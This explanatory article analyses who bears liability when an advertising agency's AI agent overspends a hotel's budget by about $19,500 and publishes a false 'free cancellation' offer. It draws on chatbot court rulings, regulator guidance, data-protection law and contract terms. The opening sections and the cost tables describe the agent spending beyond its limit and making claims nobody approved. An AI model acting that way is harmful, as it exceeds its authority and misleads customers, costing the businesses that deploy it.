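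The hotel can ask the agency to correct the advertisement, refund its fee and pay for the loss. Refunding a full month's fee would cover only a fifth of the loss, and a refund may be partial, as when Deloitte's client got back about 22% of its fee. To claim the rest, the hotel has to show that the agency broke the contract or failed to take reasonable care. This is fairly easy to show for the overspending if the contract states a spending limit, but harder for the false offer if a hotel employee approved the advertisement.

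### Why nobody can blame the AI

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early ruling on this question. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel, a rule that was stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

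Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

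Moffatt won by proving that he relied on the chatbot's answer and suffered a loss as a result. A guest misled by the hotel's advertisement might have to prove the same things. But small-claims decisions carry little weight as precedent, and the chatbot only gave information.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany considered a more detailed version of the same defence. A chatbot had told a user that the two doctors who run Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its training material contained no false statements about the doctors' qualifications.

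The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control, citing how easily the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter. The company did this immediately after a complaint but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, so the court ordered it not to repeat them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the doctors liable, but the order is against their company, which may appeal.

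The German court also held that the company answers for its contractor. Under the same rule, a German hotel could not defend itself by saying that its agency ran the agent.

American law is less settled. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit calls responsibility for an agent's actions an open question, though it expects courts not to treat agents as independent legal actors. According to DLA Piper, California's AB 316 already bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was somebody else's. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expects technology providers to argue that they took reasonable precautions.

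Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat an AI agent like a human representative of whoever deploys it. They were responding to a German ruling that, as Willison notes, held Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews. The court in Hamm reached a similar result by treating the AI as a tool. The difference could matter in a later case, because a company can sometimes deny responsibility for a human representative who exceeded their authority, but that defense doesn't apply to a tool, which has no authority.

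An American appeals court also used the word "tool" in a dispute about agents that visit other companies' websites. Amazon had obtained an order keeping Perplexity's AI browser off its site, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer. The court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. It did not decide whether the result would differ for an agent built differently.

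Website owners can still enforce their terms of use against an agency whose research agents breach them. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an appeal under the same anti-hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found that its scraping had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

### What regulators can ask about the false offer

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied it. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) confirms that these powers apply to agents' conduct as they do to people's.

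In one of the guidance's examples, a marketing campaign, prices must include all unavoidable charges, offers must be genuine, and someone with suitable experience should regularly review the campaign, especially its statements to the public. The guidance does not require a person to approve every change, but the business should correct problems quickly, so the hotel's regulator would want to know why nobody looked at the advertisement all weekend.

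The agency can be directly responsible too. UK consumer law also applies to people who act on a business's behalf. The Advertising Standards Authority enforces a separate advertising code, which places primary responsibility on the advertiser but still requires agencies to comply.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. It can also act against an agency that helped prepare an advertisement it knew, or should have known, was deceptive. An agency that let an AI agent rewrite cancellation terms unchecked would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

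Paavana Kumar, a partner at the law firm Davis+Gilbert, says in Indie Agency News' *AI Legal Risks* (2026) that agents make existing rules harder to follow, because an agent can rotate and personalise claims faster than anyone can check them, but that they don't create new kinds of liability. She also warns that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, particularly in California, can bring their own cases.

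### Guest data and the EU AI Act

If the agent also used the hotel's guest list, for example to exclude past guests from the campaign, data-protection law adds duties. Under the EU and UK GDPR, the hotel is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The agency is normally a processor, which may use the data only on the hotel's documented instructions. An AI vendor that receives the data through the agency is another processor, and the agency needs the hotel's authorisation before involving it.

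| Party | What a regulator can ask about the false offer | What it can ask about guest data |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | The evidence for the claim, a correction, and possibly a fine or compensation | Its legal basis for using the data and its contract with the agency |
| Agency | Its part in preparing the claim and the checks it made | Proof that it followed instructions, secured the data and had permission to involve the vendor |
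| AI vendor | Usually little, since it neither wrote the brief nor placed the advertisement | Proof that it secured the data and used it only as instructed |

If the agent leaks the list, the agency must tell the hotel without undue delay. The hotel generally has 72 hours from learning of the leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can't assess that risk without knowing which guests' details the agent sent and where, so it needs the agency's log quickly. These duties do not arise if the agent works only with campaign totals, or repairs a booking form on a staging site with invented guest data.

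The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments that year gave providers of existing content generators a few more months to start marking their output as AI-generated.

- People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
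- A business that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. This includes a realistic but false picture of a real place, such as a generated photograph of the hotel's pool.
- A business that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties don't apply to an agent that fixes code or adjusts bids, because it neither talks to the public nor publishes anything. Ordinary advertising copy for a hotel room is unlikely to count as text on a matter of public interest. The Act's much stricter rules for high-risk systems don't normally cover such agents either, but they can cover one that targets job advertisements, so an agency with recruitment clients should take legal advice.

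### What the contract should settle

Trade bodies offer model clauses, but most cover AI that generates material rather than agents that act. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents US advertisers, says its 2023 media-buying template requires agencies to get the advertiser's consent before using any AI application. The ANA's *Generative AI Use in Advertising Contracts* page describes a later rider for creative work.

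Under the rider described in AdExchanger's *Inside The ANA's New Legal Gen AI Template For Advertisers And Agencies*, an agency must tell the client when it uses AI for any work output, and a person must have some oversight of the work. In return, the client acknowledges that AI-generated work "may not be completely error-free or up to date". An agency might cite this acknowledgment to defend the hotel's false offer, so the hotel should add to the rider that it accepts errors in drafts but not in published claims about prices or cancellation.

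In the UK, the advertisers' body ISBA published a *Generative AI Supplemental Agreement* (2024) for media agencies. ISBA and the agencies' body, the IPA, also included clauses on generative AI in their 2025 framework contract for creative services (ISBA, 2025). Lewis Silkin's *New industry template for Creative Services Framework Agreement launched* (2025) notes that the new version no longer includes a schedule for simple software development. An agency that also builds the client's website will need separate terms for that work.

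Indie Agency News offers wording that fits the hotel's problem more closely. It separately defines agentic tools as systems that carry out transactions, publish content or deal with other companies' services without a person reviewing each action as it happens. It suggests that an agency get the client's written approval before using such a tool for anything in the client's name or with financial implications. Because every bid has financial implications, the hotel and the agency should approve a range of actions in advance and set dollar limits.

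The table suggests terms for the hotel's contract.

| Term | What the hotel and agency could agree |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agency lists each agent, its vendor and the accounts it can change |
| Permitted actions | The agent may change budgets up to a total of $1,200 a day, which the platform enforces |
| Approval | A named hotel manager approves every new claim about prices or cancellation |
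| Liability | The agency repays all spending above the limit, outside its general liability cap |
| Confidentiality | Guest data goes only to named business services that do not train models on it |
| Ownership | The hotel owns the finished work, and the contract states who pays if somebody claims it infringes their rights |
| Logs | The hotel can see any change to its account within one working day |

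Confidentiality depends partly on which version of a product the agency's staff use. Providers generally agree not to train on an enterprise customer's data without consent, but rarely offer this for their public versions, according to the advertising trade body IAB's *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025). A contract can also cover prompts, which may reveal a client's plans. The Washington Department of Enterprise Services' *Template Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025) include terms on who owns prompts and on keeping them confidential.

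The hotel can own an image and still face a claim that it copies someone else's. The ANA rider gives the client the copyright where copyright exists, but warns that the same tool may produce similar work for others. The client might then be unable to stop a rival from using a nearly identical picture.

Kumar recommends recording the tool, prompt, reviewer and date, and keeping the record for the length of the contract plus the period in which someone could sue. That record would help in a copyright dispute, but resolving the hotel's case would also require the audit log of what the agent changed in the account, because a prompt to "stay within budget" would not show who entered $10,000.

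### Who pays the $19,500

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another. The agency can negotiate its own cap with the hotel, but often can't negotiate its vendor's. The IAB notes that many AI tools come only on fixed terms, which vendors seldom change outside large deals. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. At $300 a month, that would be $3,600. This evidence comes second-hand from a blog, so an agency should check its own contract.

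| Agency's cap towards the hotel | Hotel bears | Agency bears | Vendor pays at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's fees ($4,000) | $15,500 | $400 | $3,600 |
| Three months' fees ($12,000) | $7,500 | $8,400 | $3,600 |
| Twelve months' fees ($48,000) | $0 | $15,900 | $3,600 |

The vendor would probably pay nothing. To recover even $3,600, the agency would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and the vendor could answer that the agency had let the agent change budgets without a limit. The advertising platform could reply that it delivered the advertising somebody ordered. Under the lowest cap, the agency might bear as little as $400, which gives it little financial reason to supervise the agent properly.

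Vendors also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims by third parties. Those Kumar describes concern intellectual property infringement, so they would not cover a false cancellation offer or an overspent budget. They also have exceptions, for instance if the customer's prompt was itself infringing. If a designer edits a generated picture, the indemnity covers only the version the platform delivered. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may pass on that firm's indemnities without adding any of its own.

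Indie Agency News suggests that agencies should likewise pass on vendors' indemnities and guarantee only what they control themselves. That is reasonable for a hidden fault in a model, but it should not excuse the hotel's agency, which controlled the agent's permissions and spending cap.

### Insurance

An agency's professional liability insurance, which covers claims that its work caused a client a loss, may not pay when an AI agent errs, because some insurers now exclude AI-related claims. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide for firms that sell services, reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has an exclusion for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI, and that W.R. Berkley has one for AI-related claims in several kinds of policy, including professional liability. The guide relies on law firms' accounts and does not show how many agencies' policies contain such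 terms.

Wording as broad as Hamilton's could affect a claim even when AI played a small part. If an employee wrote the false offer and an agent only scheduled the advertisement, the insurer might still argue that the claim involved AI. The agency should describe its agents to the insurer and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers both overspending and false claims.

The same guide reports that by January 2026 several insurers wanted firms to give formal assurances about their AI controls at renewal. An agency should be careful what it promises, because if it states that a person reviews all AI work and its records show that nobody reviewed the hotel's advertisement, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the claim.

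### Who gains from the agent, and who pays for repairs

How an agency charges also affects who pays for an error. Suppose a landing page takes ten hours by hand. With an agent, it takes four hours of staff time, including checks, and $20 of tokens. The agency charges $100 an hour, and staff time costs it $60 an hour.

| | Billing by the hour | Fixed price of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays, by hand | $1,000 | $1,000 |
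| Client pays, with the agent | $400 | $1,000 |
| Agency's margin, by hand | $400 | $400 |
| Agency's margin, with the agent | $140 | $740 |
| Five hours of repairs | Client pays $500 more, and the agency gains $200 | Agency loses $300 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the saving from using an agent and the agency earns less from each page, so the agency has a reason to avoid the agent or use it without telling the client. It can also charge for repairing the agent's mistakes unless the contract makes repairs free. Under a fixed price, the agency keeps the saving but pays to repair any mistakes it finds before delivery, so it may be tempted to check less.

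Payment by result gives the agency a reason to care whether the work succeeds, but a false claim can also improve the result. If the hotel pays $20 per booking and the "free cancellation" advertisement attracts 30 guests who later cancel, the agency earns $600 from its agent's mistake. Paying only after guests have stayed removes that reward. The agency then bears risks it can't control, such as the hotel raising its prices, and will want to agree in advance which bookings count.

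A fee based on advertising spending is the worst kind in this case because the agency would profit from its agent's mistake. At 10%, it would earn $2,250 from the extra $22,500 the agent spent. The contract should therefore base the fee on the approved budget.
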